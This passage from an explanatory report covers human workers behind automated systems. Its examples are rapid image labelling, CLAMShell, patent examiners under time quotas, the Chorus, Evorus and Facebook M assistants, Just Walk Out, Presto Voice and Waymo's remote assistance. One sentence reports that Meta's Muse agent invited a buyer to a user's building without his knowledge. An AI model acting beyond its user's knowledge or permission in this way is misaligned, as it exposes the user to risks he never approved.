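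2. The software treats every press as evidence about the pictures shown shortly before it. Those shown about μ earlier get the most weight.
3. Several workers see the same pictures, each in a different random order.
4. The software combines the evidence from all the workers and labels every picture above a chosen threshold as a dog. It can also take into account an image classifier's guess about each picture.

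A press at time t gives a picture shown at time s a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(t-s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With the averages from the dot test, the picture four places back gets the most weight, but the one three places back gets 72% as much and the one five places back gets 43% as much. A single press therefore cannot identify the dog. Another worker sees the dog next to different pictures, so only the dog gets a high weight from both workers.

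Krishna and colleagues compared five workers using this method with three who labelled pictures at their own pace. In this table, precision is the share of chosen pictures that showed the subject, and recall is the share of pictures of the subject that the workers found.

| Subject | Own-pace time per picture | Speed-up | Precision (own pace / rapid) | Recall (own pace / rapid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
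| A dog | 1.5 s | 9 times | 99% / 99% | 99% / 94% |
| A person riding a motorcycle | 1.7 s | 10 times | 97% / 98% | 99% / 83% |
| People eating breakfast | 1.9 s | 11 times | 93% / 90% | 89% / 74% |

The speed-up is a ratio of total working times. For the motorcycle pictures, three workers at 1.7 seconds each spend 5.1 seconds, and five at 0.1 seconds each spend 0.5 seconds. Breakfast has the largest speed-up only because people working at their own pace took longer on it. The rapid workers saw every picture for the same 0.1 seconds, and they missed more of the difficult ones. With ten workers, recall rose to 96% and the method was still five times faster.

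The method increases capacity more than it reduces latency. With a large collection, the same reviewers can handle many more pictures. A user with a single picture would still have to wait for workers to arrive and for the rest of the stream, which takes ten seconds to show 100 pictures. The method also works for some kinds of text. Workers sorted articles of about 105 words by topic in two seconds each, down from 14, with almost the same precision, but recall fell from 94% to 81%.

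Its weaknesses matter more for safety checks than for building a collection. When workers had to react to pictures *without* a dog, recall fell to 31%, and the researchers had to slow the stream to half a second per picture to bring it back to 90%. Confirming that a picture has no dog takes longer than spotting one because workers must search the whole picture. Of the pictures that workers missed in the main test, 72% were unusual examples of their subject. A customer collecting dog pictures can make up for a missed otterhound by labelling more pictures, but someone checking an automated system is often looking for the unusual case.

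### Duplicating slow tasks and replacing slow workers

*CLAMShell* (Haas, Wang and colleagues, 2015) addresses the delay caused by a few very slow answers. It examines a project in which Mechanical Turk workers had completed about 60,000 tasks labelling medical abstracts. The median task took four minutes, but one in ten took more than an hour, and even workers who averaged a minute sometimes took an hour. A customer who needs a whole batch of answers before continuing has to wait for the slowest one.

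Their system, CLAMShell, starts with a retainer pool and gives each worker a task. Once every task in the batch has someone working on it, anyone who finishes early gets a copy of a task that is still open. CLAMShell accepts the first answer, moves the other worker to another task and pays them for the unfinished work. In simulations, picking the task to copy at random worked as well as knowing in advance which would be slowest, because the fast workers soon got through all the open tasks.

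With real workers, duplication made batches finish 2.5 to 5 times as fast and reduced the standard deviation of task times by a factor of five to ten, but it cost up to twice as much. Having far more workers than tasks added little benefit, because even fast workers kept losing their tasks to someone else. Each time, they had to click through a message, which took seconds, and they felt they were not being allowed to work. Haas and colleagues recommend between three and four workers for every four tasks.

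CLAMShell also replaces workers who are slow on average, and it trains new ones in the background so that the pool never has to wait for them. Suppose a share q of all available workers is slow, with a mean time of μₛ, and the rest have a mean time of μ_f. After n rounds of replacing the slow ones with random newcomers, the average for the pool is

$$(1-q^{\,n+1})\mu_f+q^{\,n+1}\mu_s$$

If half the workers average 4 seconds and half average 12, three rounds of replacing the slow ones cut the overall average from 8 seconds to 4.5. The real pool improved more slowly, partly because the same person can be quick on one task and slow on the next. Replacement made little difference to the simplest tasks, but the most complex ones, with ten pictures each, finished 1.8 times as fast. It also saved the customer money on longer tasks, because the work finished sooner and workers spent less time on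 retainer.

The time limit for replacing a worker has to be one that good workers can meet. Eight seconds per label worked best in these experiments. At two or four seconds, even good workers were too slow, so CLAMShell kept replacing them with newcomers who were no faster.

The two techniques at first interfered with each other. When a fast worker finishes a slow worker's task, the slow worker's full time is never recorded, so the slow worker looks faster than they are. The number of workers replaced per batch therefore fell from about 30 to fewer than five. Haas and colleagues corrected for this by counting how often each worker lost a task to someone else. A manager whose dashboard records only completed reviews would overestimate slow reviewers' speed in the same way.

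With all its techniques running, CLAMShell collected 500 labels about seven times as fast as an ordinary Mechanical Turk job. It stopped a worker only when another worker had already answered. A fixed limit on task time is harsher because it stops the work whether or not anyone has finished.

### What less time does to patent examination

The best evidence on the drawbacks of such limits comes from much slower work. At the United States Patent and Trademark Office, an examiner spends an average of 19 hours on each application, spread over months or years. The office enforces its time allowances through output quotas, which it checks every two weeks, so an examiner who spends too long on one application has to make up the time on others.

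Each promotion reduces an examiner's time allowance by 10 to 15%. For a patent application in artificial intelligence, a junior examiner at grade GS-7 on the civil service pay scale gets 45.1 hours, and a senior one at GS-14 gets 23.4. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these promotions as a natural experiment. It compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, covering about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications.

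The patent office granted 68% of the applications in the data. An examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at pay grade GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after allowing for years of experience. Promoted examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious. To show that an invention is obvious, an examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents, which takes longer than establishing most other grounds for rejection.

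As examiners became more senior, the European and Japanese patent offices became less likely to agree with their grants when inventors applied for the same patents there. Both offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application, which suggests that senior examiners don't grant more patents simply because they are better at recognising good applications. Grant rates rose even after the early promotions, by 3.8 points from GS-7 to GS-9 alone. Only the last two promotions let examiners approve patents without a colleague's signature, so any leniency from that authority can't explain the earlier increases.

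Rushed examiners tend to err in the applicant's favour because the law requires them to grant any application they cannot give a reason to reject, and because a grant needs almost no written justification. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that applicants were no more likely to appeal when a rushed examiner rejected them, which suggests that time pressure produces more wrongful grants than wrongful rejections.

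Adding more rushed examiners would not solve this problem, because examiners who all skip the same long search will tend to grant the same weak patent. Extra labellers help when they each miss different dogs, since they can then correct one another. A time cap suits small, independent tasks, as long as several people answer each one and a missed item does little harm. It suits captioning less well, because a lost word can change the meaning of the sentence around it. It works badly when a reviewer has to search widely or connect many pieces of evidence, especially if the system treats silence as approval. Programmers who review a coding agent's actions are similarly tempted to approve them, since one click lets the work continue and an objection takes thought.

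Patent examiners may come under more time pressure. Naito notes that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November number, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

Frakes and Wasserman have argued for giving patent examiners more time. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reported their estimate that doubling examination time would lower the US grant rate by 19 percentage points. Jotwell reports their calculation that the additional work would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in the costs of obtaining and litigating patents.

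## Chat assistants with people behind them: Chorus, Evorus and Facebook M

Work on a chat assistant has no fixed size, unlike labeling a picture, because the user can ask for anything and may keep asking for an hour. In the mid-2010s, voice assistants such as Apple's Siri could handle only a narrow set of requests, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and engineers at Facebook each built assistants that relied on human workers. Both groups expected software to take over more of the work as it learned from the workers' answers.

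### Chorus

Chorus looked like a single contact in Google Hangouts, a messaging app, but a group of Mechanical Turk workers wrote its replies. Huang, Lasecki and colleagues (2017), in *Is there anything else I can help you with?*, describe its first month of public use, from May to June 2016. A conversation worked as follows:

1. The user's first message made Chorus advertise ten places on Mechanical Turk. An automatic greeting warned the user that a reply might take a few minutes.
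2. Any worker could propose a reply. The others saw it and could vote for it or propose their own.
3. Chorus sent a reply once its votes reached 40% of the number of workers present. With five workers, that meant two votes.
4. Workers noted useful facts, such as the user's location, on a shared board beside the chat. Latecomers could read the board and the user's earlier conversations.
5. Workers earned points for proposing, voting, noting facts and waiting, and the points became bonus pay.

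Over the month, 59 users held 320 conversations, which lasted just under 11 minutes on average. After the first week, the first reply from a worker took an average of 72 seconds. A quarter of conversations got one within 30 seconds and 88% within two minutes, but a few users waited more than five minutes. Chorus's average was about three times the 24 seconds that people take to respond by instant message, according to a study that Huang and colleagues cite.

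The vote blocked only two of the roughly twenty messages that workers proposed per conversation. When only one or two workers had arrived, Chorus sent their messages without a vote, because waiting for more would have taken too long. A malicious worker who arrived early could therefore send the user anything. One user who asked how to back up a database received a link to a television comedy clip, and a worker falsely told another user that Chorus had to verify the user's real name.

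Workers also struggled to tell when a conversation was over. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so each conversation needed an end, but people rarely say when they have finished chatting. Workers kept asking whether the user needed anything else, and one user asked them why. Another user said "Thanks" after 40 minutes of silence, which opened a new session and restarted recruiting. Workers complained about long waits even though they earned points for waiting.

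Chorus appeared to be a single assistant, but it gave inconsistent answers about itself, telling one user that it was in the United Kingdom and another that it was in Florida. The appearance could also harm the workers. One user, apparently believing that Chorus was software, sent them threats and hate speech over nearly three conversations, then apologised on realising that people were reading.

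Each conversation cost $5.05 on average. Huang and colleagues later changed how many workers they recruited and how much they paid for each action, which cut the cost to $2.29 but raised the average wait for a first reply to 110 seconds.

### Evorus

Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018) tried to reduce the cost by adding software to Chorus at three points. The new system, Evorus, still recruited workers through Ignition and relied on them to approve replies.

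The first addition chooses which of several existing chatbots should propose a reply. Evorus scores each chatbot against the user's message:

$$\text{score}=\frac{A+24.9}{N+83}\times\frac{d_{\text{all}}}{d_{\text{bot}}+d_{\text{all}}}$$

A is the number of the chatbot's replies that workers have accepted, and N is the number of user messages since the chatbot joined. The distance d_bot is how far the new message is from those the chatbot has answered successfully, and d_all is how far it is from the average user message. To measure these distances, Evorus represents each word by 200 numbers, chosen so that related words have similar numbers, and averages them over the message.

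The constants start each new chatbot as if workers had accepted about 25 of its first 83 replies, or 30%. If workers then accept 50 replies over the next 100 user messages, the first fraction rises to 41%. If they accept ten, it falls to 19%. Evorus calls the chatbot with the highest score and another at random, so low-scoring chatbots can still improve their records. One weakness is that N includes messages on every subject, so a weather chatbot's score falls whenever users talk about something else. In the trial, Evorus ranked the weather chatbot first for 47% of messages about the weather, and the restaurant chatbot first for only 20% of messages about restaurants.

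The second addition reuses old answers. Evorus started with 3,814 user messages from Chorus, paired with replies that workers had accepted without objection. It finds the old messages most similar to the new one and proposes one of their replies.

The third addition is a program that learned from 2,356 Chorus messages which ones workers tended to approve, and votes for a new message when its confidence is high enough. This is a small-scale case of *predicted approval*, in which a model estimates what a human reviewer would have decided and the system uses that estimate instead of asking. AI safety researchers have proposed the same idea for supervising much more capable systems.

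The program was not very selective. Workers had approved 71% of the messages in its training data, so a program that voted for every message would have been right that often. Evorus's program was right 74% of the time, and it voted for 87% of the messages workers had voted down. Its three most useful clues came from the past record of the worker who wrote the message.

Huang and colleagues made the program more cautious by raising the confidence it needed. To find the best threshold, they estimated how many reward points it would save per message:

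$$\text{saving}=600\times\text{TPR}-889\times\text{FPR}$$

TPR is the share of good messages that the program votes for, and FPR is the share of bad ones. A correct vote saves the 600 points that a worker would have earned for casting it and for agreeing with the others. A mistaken vote costs 889 points on average, because it often sends a bad message and so triggers bonuses for the workers who wrote and supported it. The formula counts only workers' pay, not the annoyance to a user who gets a bad reply. The researchers chose a slightly stricter threshold than the one that saved the most, but the program still voted for about 40% of the messages that workers had voted down. As a safeguard, a message with an automatic vote also needed at least one human vote, and the program could not vote for chatbots' replies.

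### What Evorus saved

The public trial lasted more than five months in 2017 and covered 281 conversations with 80 users. For the first 113 conversations, Evorus used automatic voting and four chatbots picked at random. The researchers then switched off all automation for 129 conversations. In the final 39, they added the chatbot scores and used automation in a random half of them. The main results compare the first two periods. The bottom row of the table is the cost per reply multiplied by the number of replies.

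| | People only | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| User messages per conversation | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Workers' replies per conversation | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| Automated replies per conversation | 0 | about 1.9 |
| Human votes per reply sent | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Cost per reply sent | 21.1 cents | 14.2 cents |
| Approximate cost per conversation | $2.74 | $2.21 |

Chatbots supplied 12.4% of the replies. (*Evorus* gives their number per conversation as 13.58, but this looks like a misprint, because the percentage implies about 1.9.) Workers cast 14% fewer votes per reply, and each reply cost 33% less. However, workers wrote about as many replies per conversation as before, so the chatbots mostly added replies instead of replacing the workers' own. The cost of a conversation therefore fell by only about 19%. Some of this drop may have other causes, since the two periods covered different months and had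 different mixes of users.

The chatbot whose replies workers accepted most often chose at random from 13 stock phrases, such as asking whether the user needed anything else, regardless of what the user had said. Workers accepted 42% of its proposals, compared with 31% to 33% of the other chatbots' and 72% of each other's. Much of the automation therefore replaced the easiest part of the work.

Huang and colleagues did not measure whether users waited less, but the design suggests that any reduction would have been small. In the first period, Evorus called a chatbot only every 30 seconds, and a worker had to vote for the reply before the user saw it. Someone starting a conversation still had to wait for the first worker to arrive. In the final period, Evorus called chatbots every ten seconds, but their replies needed two human votes.

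Automation's effect on quality is also less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 conversations on a five-point scale. Those with automated replies scored 0.1 points higher for satisfaction and comfort, but 0.3 lower for clarity and almost 0.4 lower for responsiveness. Huang and colleagues concluded that automation had not made the conversations worse, but they reported no significance test for these differences. Users' own ratings in the final period were higher with automation (4.5 against 4.0), but only four people rated an automated conversation.

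### Facebook M

Facebook announced M in August 2015 as an assistant inside its Messenger app that could shop, book restaurants and arrange travel. In a launch post quoted by Opus Research (2015), David Marcus, the head of Messenger, described M as artificial intelligence "trained and supervised by people". Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, called it "primarily powered by people", according to Gizmodo.

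The people behind M were contractors called trainers. Software drafted a reply to the user's message, and a trainer either sent it or wrote a better one, as BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* explains. Either choice gave the software an example to learn from. Trainers also did jobs the software could not attempt, such as drawing pictures. Smith (2015) added that people were needed to check that purchases were reasonable and legal.

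Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant 'M' isn't actually a robot* reports that Facebook confirmed early on that people monitored every exchange with M from start to finish. People may have been less involved by 2017. Big Medium, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a person taking over when the software could not work out what the user wanted.

M began with a few hundred users in the San Francisco Bay Area and never grew much. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) puts the total at about 2,000, and Business Insider's *Facebook is killing off M* says only a few thousand people ever had access.

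Only a few journalists published times for M's answers. In October 2015, the reporter Alex Kantrowitz asked M for four tickets to the opening night of a *Star Wars* film, which his boss had spent three hours failing to get. He wrote in BuzzFeed News' *My Life With Facebook's M* that M found them in six minutes and that they arrived by email a minute after he gave his address. In April 2016, *Facebook's new Messenger bots are the slowest way to use the internet* reported that M often took minutes to respond, sometimes only to ask a follow-up question.

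Both experiences make sense, because the acceptable response time depended on the request. Six minutes is excellent for a booking that would otherwise take hours, especially if the user can do something else meanwhile, but far too long for a weather forecast that takes a second to look up. M took both kinds of request through the same chat window, and the typing indicator didn't show users which kind of wait to expect.

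### Why M closed

Facebook shut M down on 19 January 2018. The company said it had launched the project to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant, and had learned a lot. When The Register asked why M was closing and how many people had worked on it, a spokesperson declined to answer. Explanations for the closure therefore come mostly from journalists, though some of Facebook's earlier remarks support them.

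The most common explanation is that Facebook could not have hired enough people. Luckerson (2015) had already predicted in *Here's how Facebook's new digital assistant works in the real world* that human help would not scale to Messenger's 700 million users. At launch, Facebook had "a few dozen" trainers for a few hundred users, and Marcus expected to eventually employ thousands, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*.

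Suppose, as a rough calculation, that every Messenger user sent one request a week and each took a trainer six minutes. Five thousand trainers working 40 hours a week could handle two million requests, or 0.3% of the total, and the software would have to complete the rest alone. Facebook could have afforded to hire thousands of people. When M closed, the company was adding 4,000 content moderators and said it would offer the trainers new roles.

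Staffing was therefore a problem only because automation had not caught up, and this second explanation has better evidence. *Should I make a chatbot or a better FAQ?* (Leek, 2016) describes a report that Facebook had first expected to need tens of thousands of examples to replace a person, and later put the number at millions or more. In 2017, M's leader, Laurent Landowski, said that people sometimes guessed three or five years, "but maybe it's 10 years or more". A "70% failure rate" from the same year, covered in MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate*, is weaker evidence because it described Messenger's chatbots in aggregate.

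A third explanation is that users made harder requests as they discovered what M could do. The early accounts do not show this, because the requests were hard from the start. In about his first week, Kantrowitz asked M to draw a baseball player, obtain a refund and plan a trip to the World Series. The trainers' remaining work could still have become harder as the software improved, because software learns common, simple requests first and leaves people with unusual ones that take longer. Halving the number of requests that reach people would then save less than half of their time.

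Facebook's next step suggests that the range of requests was the main obstacle. In April 2017, it released a version of M with no people behind it to all American Messenger users. This removed the wait for a person, but it also meant dropping the requests that needed one. Opus Research listed the new version's six functions, which all follow predictable steps and include suggesting stickers, sharing a location and hailing a ride.

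### The prototype and the product

In both Evorus and M, every human decision also served as a training example. This approach suited a research prototype better than a mass-market product. Evorus had only 80 users and its workers were there anyway, so automating an eighth of its replies counted as progress. M had to automate almost everything before Facebook could offer it widely. Until then, Facebook could collect examples of difficult requests only as fast as its trainers could answer them, and it had to pay for each one.

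Consumer agents in late 2026 do most of this work with software and ask the user to approve important steps. Meta's Muse needs separate approval for each purchase, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Buyers using OpenAI's Dots confirm with a fingerprint or face scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Other actions may need only a standing permission, and EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes a Toronto man whose agent invited a buyer to his building without his knowledge. Some human labour also remains hidden, since people placed some of Muse's phone calls, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Le Recul's *Meta Muse* (2026).

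## Checkout-free shops and drive-throughs: Just Walk Out and Presto Voice

Shops and fast-food restaurants sell from a fixed list, so the workers who support their automated systems have a much narrower task than Facebook M's trainers had. Two American products used remote workers for this task under very different time limits. Amazon's Just Walk Out lets shoppers leave without checking out and sends a receipt later, so a worker can check a doubtful purchase after the shopper has gone. Presto Voice takes drivers' orders at a restaurant's speaker, and in its first version a worker in another country had to enter every order while the driver waited.

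### Checking a purchase after the shopper leaves

Just Walk Out began in 2018 in a convenience store at Amazon's Seattle headquarters. Amazon (2024) describes how the system puts together a bill:

1. At the entrance, it links the shopper to a payment method and assigns a temporary code for that visit.
2. Cameras and sensors detect when the shopper's hand touches a product. Software works out what the shopper took and adds it to a virtual basket.
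3. When the shopper walks out, the code expires. Amazon charges the shopper and sends a receipt.

The second step can go wrong if, for example, two people reach into the same fridge and one leaves with a yoghurt. Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice-president who helped invent the system, told Del Rey (2024) in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* that if the software's confidence falls below a threshold, a person may verify the visit before the receipt goes out. He said staff also study visits close to the threshold, to learn what would have made the software more certain, and check a small sample of visits to measure the software's accuracy.

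Review is asynchronous for shoppers, who can leave before it is finished, although they don't get a receipt until then. Reviewers work from recorded clips and can replay unclear moments. Managers can let cases build up over a busy lunchtime and clear them in the afternoon. Amazon also has the shopper's payment details, so it can charge the right amount after the shopper has left with the goods.

The drawback was that receipts arrived late. Fortune (2024) reported that they took between a few minutes and a few hours, which was impractical for large purchases. Someone buying a sandwich already knows roughly what it costs, but someone buying a week's groceries may want to know the total, and whether a coupon has worked, while there is still time to put something back. That shopper needs the information before reaching the exit, so even an instant receipt at the door would be too late.

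In April 2024, Amazon said it would remove Just Walk Out from the 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods shops in the United States that used it. Amazon Fresh shoppers would instead get the Dash Cart, a trolley with a screen that shows a running total. Shoppers scan and weigh items themselves, so they can notice a mistake immediately. Kumar also cited cost, since the cost of the trolleys depends on the number of shoppers, whereas the cost of Just Walk Out depends on the floor area it covers.

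### The dispute over 700 reviews

In May 2023, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Just Walk Out team had struggled to control costs. Its main figure, quoted by Retail Insight Network, was about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-May 2022. Amazon's internal target was 20 to 50. In a later article, The Information said that more than 1,000 people in India had worked on the system, labelling footage to train the software and double-checking some transactions. The 2023 report attracted little notice until April 2024, when it spread widely after news of the removal, sometimes as a claim that people in India watched shoppers live.

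Amazon denied this. In Futurum Group's *Amazon Under Fire*, Jon Jenkins, who ran Just Walk Out, said that staff "validate a small portion of shopping visits" from recorded clips. Kumar said that Amazon had labelled a large share of early visits to its bigger shops to train the software, but not while producing the receipts. He thought 700 in 1,000 "sounds high" and declined to say what share of receipts people checked. According to The Information, Amazon also disputed the number of staff in India but agreed that they labelled footage and validated some transactions.

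The claim that people watched shoppers live is the least plausible part of the story, because nobody was waiting at a till for the answer and Amazon had no reason to pay for that speed. The purpose of the 700 reviews is less clear. An internal target suggests they were a running cost that Amazon wanted to reduce, which fits checking bills slightly better than training, but a company could set a target for either. The figure counts reviews, and one large purchase may have needed several, so people could have reviewed well below 70% of sales.

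Only checks made before a receipt is sent can delay it, so the purpose of the reviews matters for latency. It matters less for cost, because Amazon pays workers the same to watch a clip whether their answers are used to correct a bill or train a model.

### Entering an order while the driver waits

Presto Automation, a Californian company that had mostly sold tablets for paying at restaurant tables, began installing Presto Voice in late 2021. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, later investigated it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology used speech recognition to turn the driver's words into text, which appeared on the screen of a worker in a place such as the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back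 to the driver. The system could not process an order without this human in the loop.

| Technology | Period | Orders that needed a remote worker |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Auto, an outside supplier | from November 2021 | some; share unknown |
| Presto's first version | September 2022 to at least December 2023 | 100% |
| Presto's advanced version, at a few restaurants | June to at least December 2023 | about 70% |

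The remote worker was on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long the customer waits. A driver at a speaker expects something close to a conversation, so even a few seconds of silence are awkward. If the text of the order appears while the driver is still talking, the worker can enter the burger while the driver chooses a drink, and only the last item adds to the wait. The worker gets no such head start when the driver asks a question in the middle of the order, such as whether the burger has onions.

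The SEC's order contains no timings, but it quotes messages that suggest how Presto's executives saw the problem. In January 2022, one wrote that with humans in the loop "accuracy is not a major concern" and could reach 95% or more. The next day, the conversation turned to when Presto could stop relying on Hi Auto, and the executive said Presto first had to get its human workers right and reach "comparable accuracy / latency".

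Any delay also holds up the cars behind. A restaurant cannot send a driver to collect the food while someone in Manila is still reading the order, because the kitchen staff do not yet know what to cook. Just Walk Out could let customers leave before the review was finished because they already had their goods and only the bill was uncertain.

### What Presto told investors

Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto filed five registration statements claiming that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. It also reported that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so this figure could include orders that a worker in the Philippines had entered in their entirety. In January 2023, an executive objected that the company was advertising this accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

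Presto corrected its claim about Presto Voice in stages after learning of the SEC's investigation. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* contrasts the company's August 2023 claim that the system took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention" with a November filing in which Presto said that over 70% of orders needed a remote worker. In another filing in December, Presto explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that at most of the others every order needed one.

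The December filing also lowered the original figure to 85%, the average share of orders completed without help from restaurant staff across all restaurants using Presto's own technology. Staff still had to step in for about 15% of orders, even though remote workers were handling nearly all orders.

The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had misled investors. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to commit further violations but, after considering the company's finances, imposed no fine. The evidence about Presto is much firmer than the evidence about Amazon because it includes internal messages and Presto's own later filings. An escalation rate is useful only if it counts every person who handled the case, including off-site workers.

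### An illustrative cost per order

The difference in time limits also affects what each review costs. The following figures are assumptions chosen to show this, and neither company has confirmed them. Suppose that a review takes one minute and a remote worker costs $6 an hour, so each review contains 10 cents' worth of work. The cost per order is then

$$\text{cost}=\frac{e\times h\times w}{u}$$

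where e is the escalation rate, h is the handling time in hours, w is the hourly cost of a worker and u is utilisation.

Suppose also that each product has 20 workers. The shop can keep its workers busy 95% of the time. By the Erlang C formula, about three-quarters of its cases would then wait for a free worker, and the average wait would be 45 seconds. A shopper expecting an emailed receipt would not notice the delay, but a driver might well leave. The drive-through therefore pays its workers to be idle 40% of the time, because at 60% utilisation only about 2% of cases would have to wait.

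| Product and escalation rate | Utilisation | Cost per order |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, 70 reviews per 100 sales | 95% | 7.4 cents |
| Shop, 5 reviews per 100 sales | 95% | 0.5 cents |
| Drive-through, every order | 60% | 16.7 cents |
| Drive-through, 70% of orders | 60% | 11.7 cents |
| Drive-through, 5% of orders | 60% | 0.8 cents |

Under these assumptions, the same minute of work costs about 60% more when a driver is waiting for it. The escalation rate affects the cost more. A restaurant with 2,000 orders a week would pay about $17,000 a year for remote workers to enter every order, and less than $900 if they entered one in twenty. The saving would be smaller if the orders they still entered were the slow, difficult ones.

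The same one-minute order would cost 25 cents in wages if a restaurant worker on $15 an hour took it. The first version of Presto Voice needed at least as much human work per order, so it could be cheaper than a local order-taker only because remote workers earned less.

### Both products in 2026

Amazon has given up the shops in which it developed Just Walk Out. VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail* gave 1 February as the last day for most Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops. Amazon explained that it had not found "the right economic model" for large-scale expansion. But the technology has spread, from about 140 locations run by other companies in April 2024 to more than 360 in five countries. Amazon also uses it in the break rooms of more than 40 of its North American warehouses.

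Most of these places sell a few items at a time to people in a hurry. Amazon says it has cut the wait at one hospital cafeteria from 25 minutes to three. Customers who save that much time are unlikely to mind if the receipt comes late.

Presto survived too, although Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares in August 2024. In September, QSR Web's *Presto raises $10M to expand drive-thru Voice AI technology* (2026) reported that existing customers were extending their use of Presto Voice and new customers were starting to use it. Presto's former supplier, Hi Auto, has a system that takes more than a million orders a week at nearly 500 Bojangles restaurants, with a 98% success rate, according to a company statement covered in QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026).

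Independent shoppers recorded much more human help at other chains. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites a *QSR Magazine* test at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's in which AI completed 40% of orders without an employee's help, twice the previous year's share. Different suppliers and menus may explain part of the gap between 40% and 98%, but some orders counted as "successful" may also have involved a person. At Checkers and Rally's, where AI takes 1.1 million orders a month, the number that staff have to take over has halved since January.

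This handover to staff is the drive-through's safe fallback. A crew member with a headset can speak to the driver directly and knows whether the milkshake machine is working. Crew members have other work between calls, so the restaurant does not pay for idle time, but each call interrupts that work. The interruptions are most disruptive if the lunch rush brings more difficult orders and leaves nobody free in the kitchen.

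MediaPost reports that in a 2025 study by the research company Intouch Insight, 120 AI-assisted orders took 3 minutes 53 seconds on average, 22 seconds less than the overall average. Their accuracy was 83%, compared with 87% overall, but rose to 90% when employees stepped in. The four-point difference amounts to about five orders in this small sample, so the study is stronger evidence for the gain in speed than for the loss of accuracy.

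Before staff can step in, a person or software also has to notice the mistake. In the 2026 edition of the study, covered in Daily Voice's *Intouch Insight Releases Annual Drive-Thru Study For 2026* (2026), about one order in nine was still wrong across 13 chains, most of which rely largely on people. McDonald's ArchIQ system, due to reach American restaurants from 2027, will take orders and check them by weighing each bag before it leaves the window, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). Staff can then add a missing burger in a few seconds, while the driver is still there.

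## Remote assistance for robotaxis: Waymo

A robotaxi is a taxi with no driver, so when its software needs help, its operator has to connect it to people elsewhere. In February 2026, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, had more than 3,000 robotaxis in six American cities. It had about 70 people on duty at any time to respond to the cars' requests for help, half of them in the United States and half in the Philippines.

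### Advice and remote driving

In *remote driving*, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a network while watching live video. Network delay limits how fast the car can safely go. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. With that delay, a car going 30 miles an hour travels four metres before the remote driver sees a child step off the kerb.

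In *remote assistance*, the car's software does all the driving, and a person supplies only information or advice. Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, described the process in a letter to Markey:

1. The car's software encounters an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may do this even when it is confident enough to proceed.
2. Waymo's system gives the question to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of question. An easy one is whether the car is empty, and a harder one is how to get around an obstacle.
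3. The car continues to make its own decisions while the agent works. Depending on the situation, it drives on or waits.
4. When the answer arrives, the software checks it against current conditions and can reject it or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.
5. The agent goes back to the pool and takes the next question, usually from a different car.

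A remote agent is a human in the loop only if the car waits for the agent's answer. The agents are not humans on the loop, because nobody watches a particular car in case it makes a mistake.

Some companies also allow limited remote driving. In its letter to Markey, Tesla says its agents can take control as a last resort, but only if the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

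Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, thinks that Waymo understates what its agents do. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he accepts that they do not steer, but argues that telling a car the colour of a traffic light is still part of driving. He says that such an answer played a part in an earlier Waymo mishap. Waymo points to a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that its practices fit the industry's definition of remote assistance. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes describes the practice as neither new nor particularly interesting. For safety, the definition matters less than how often a car acts on an answer it cannot check.

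### How long an answer takes

McNamara put the median one-way latency at 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The average time from question to answer, including the agent's work, was "a matter of seconds". The question and the answer each cross the network once, so transmission takes about 0.3 seconds in total with an agent in the United States and 0.5 seconds with one in the Philippines. If an answer takes five seconds, at least 4.5 seconds are spent on finding an agent and on the agent's work.

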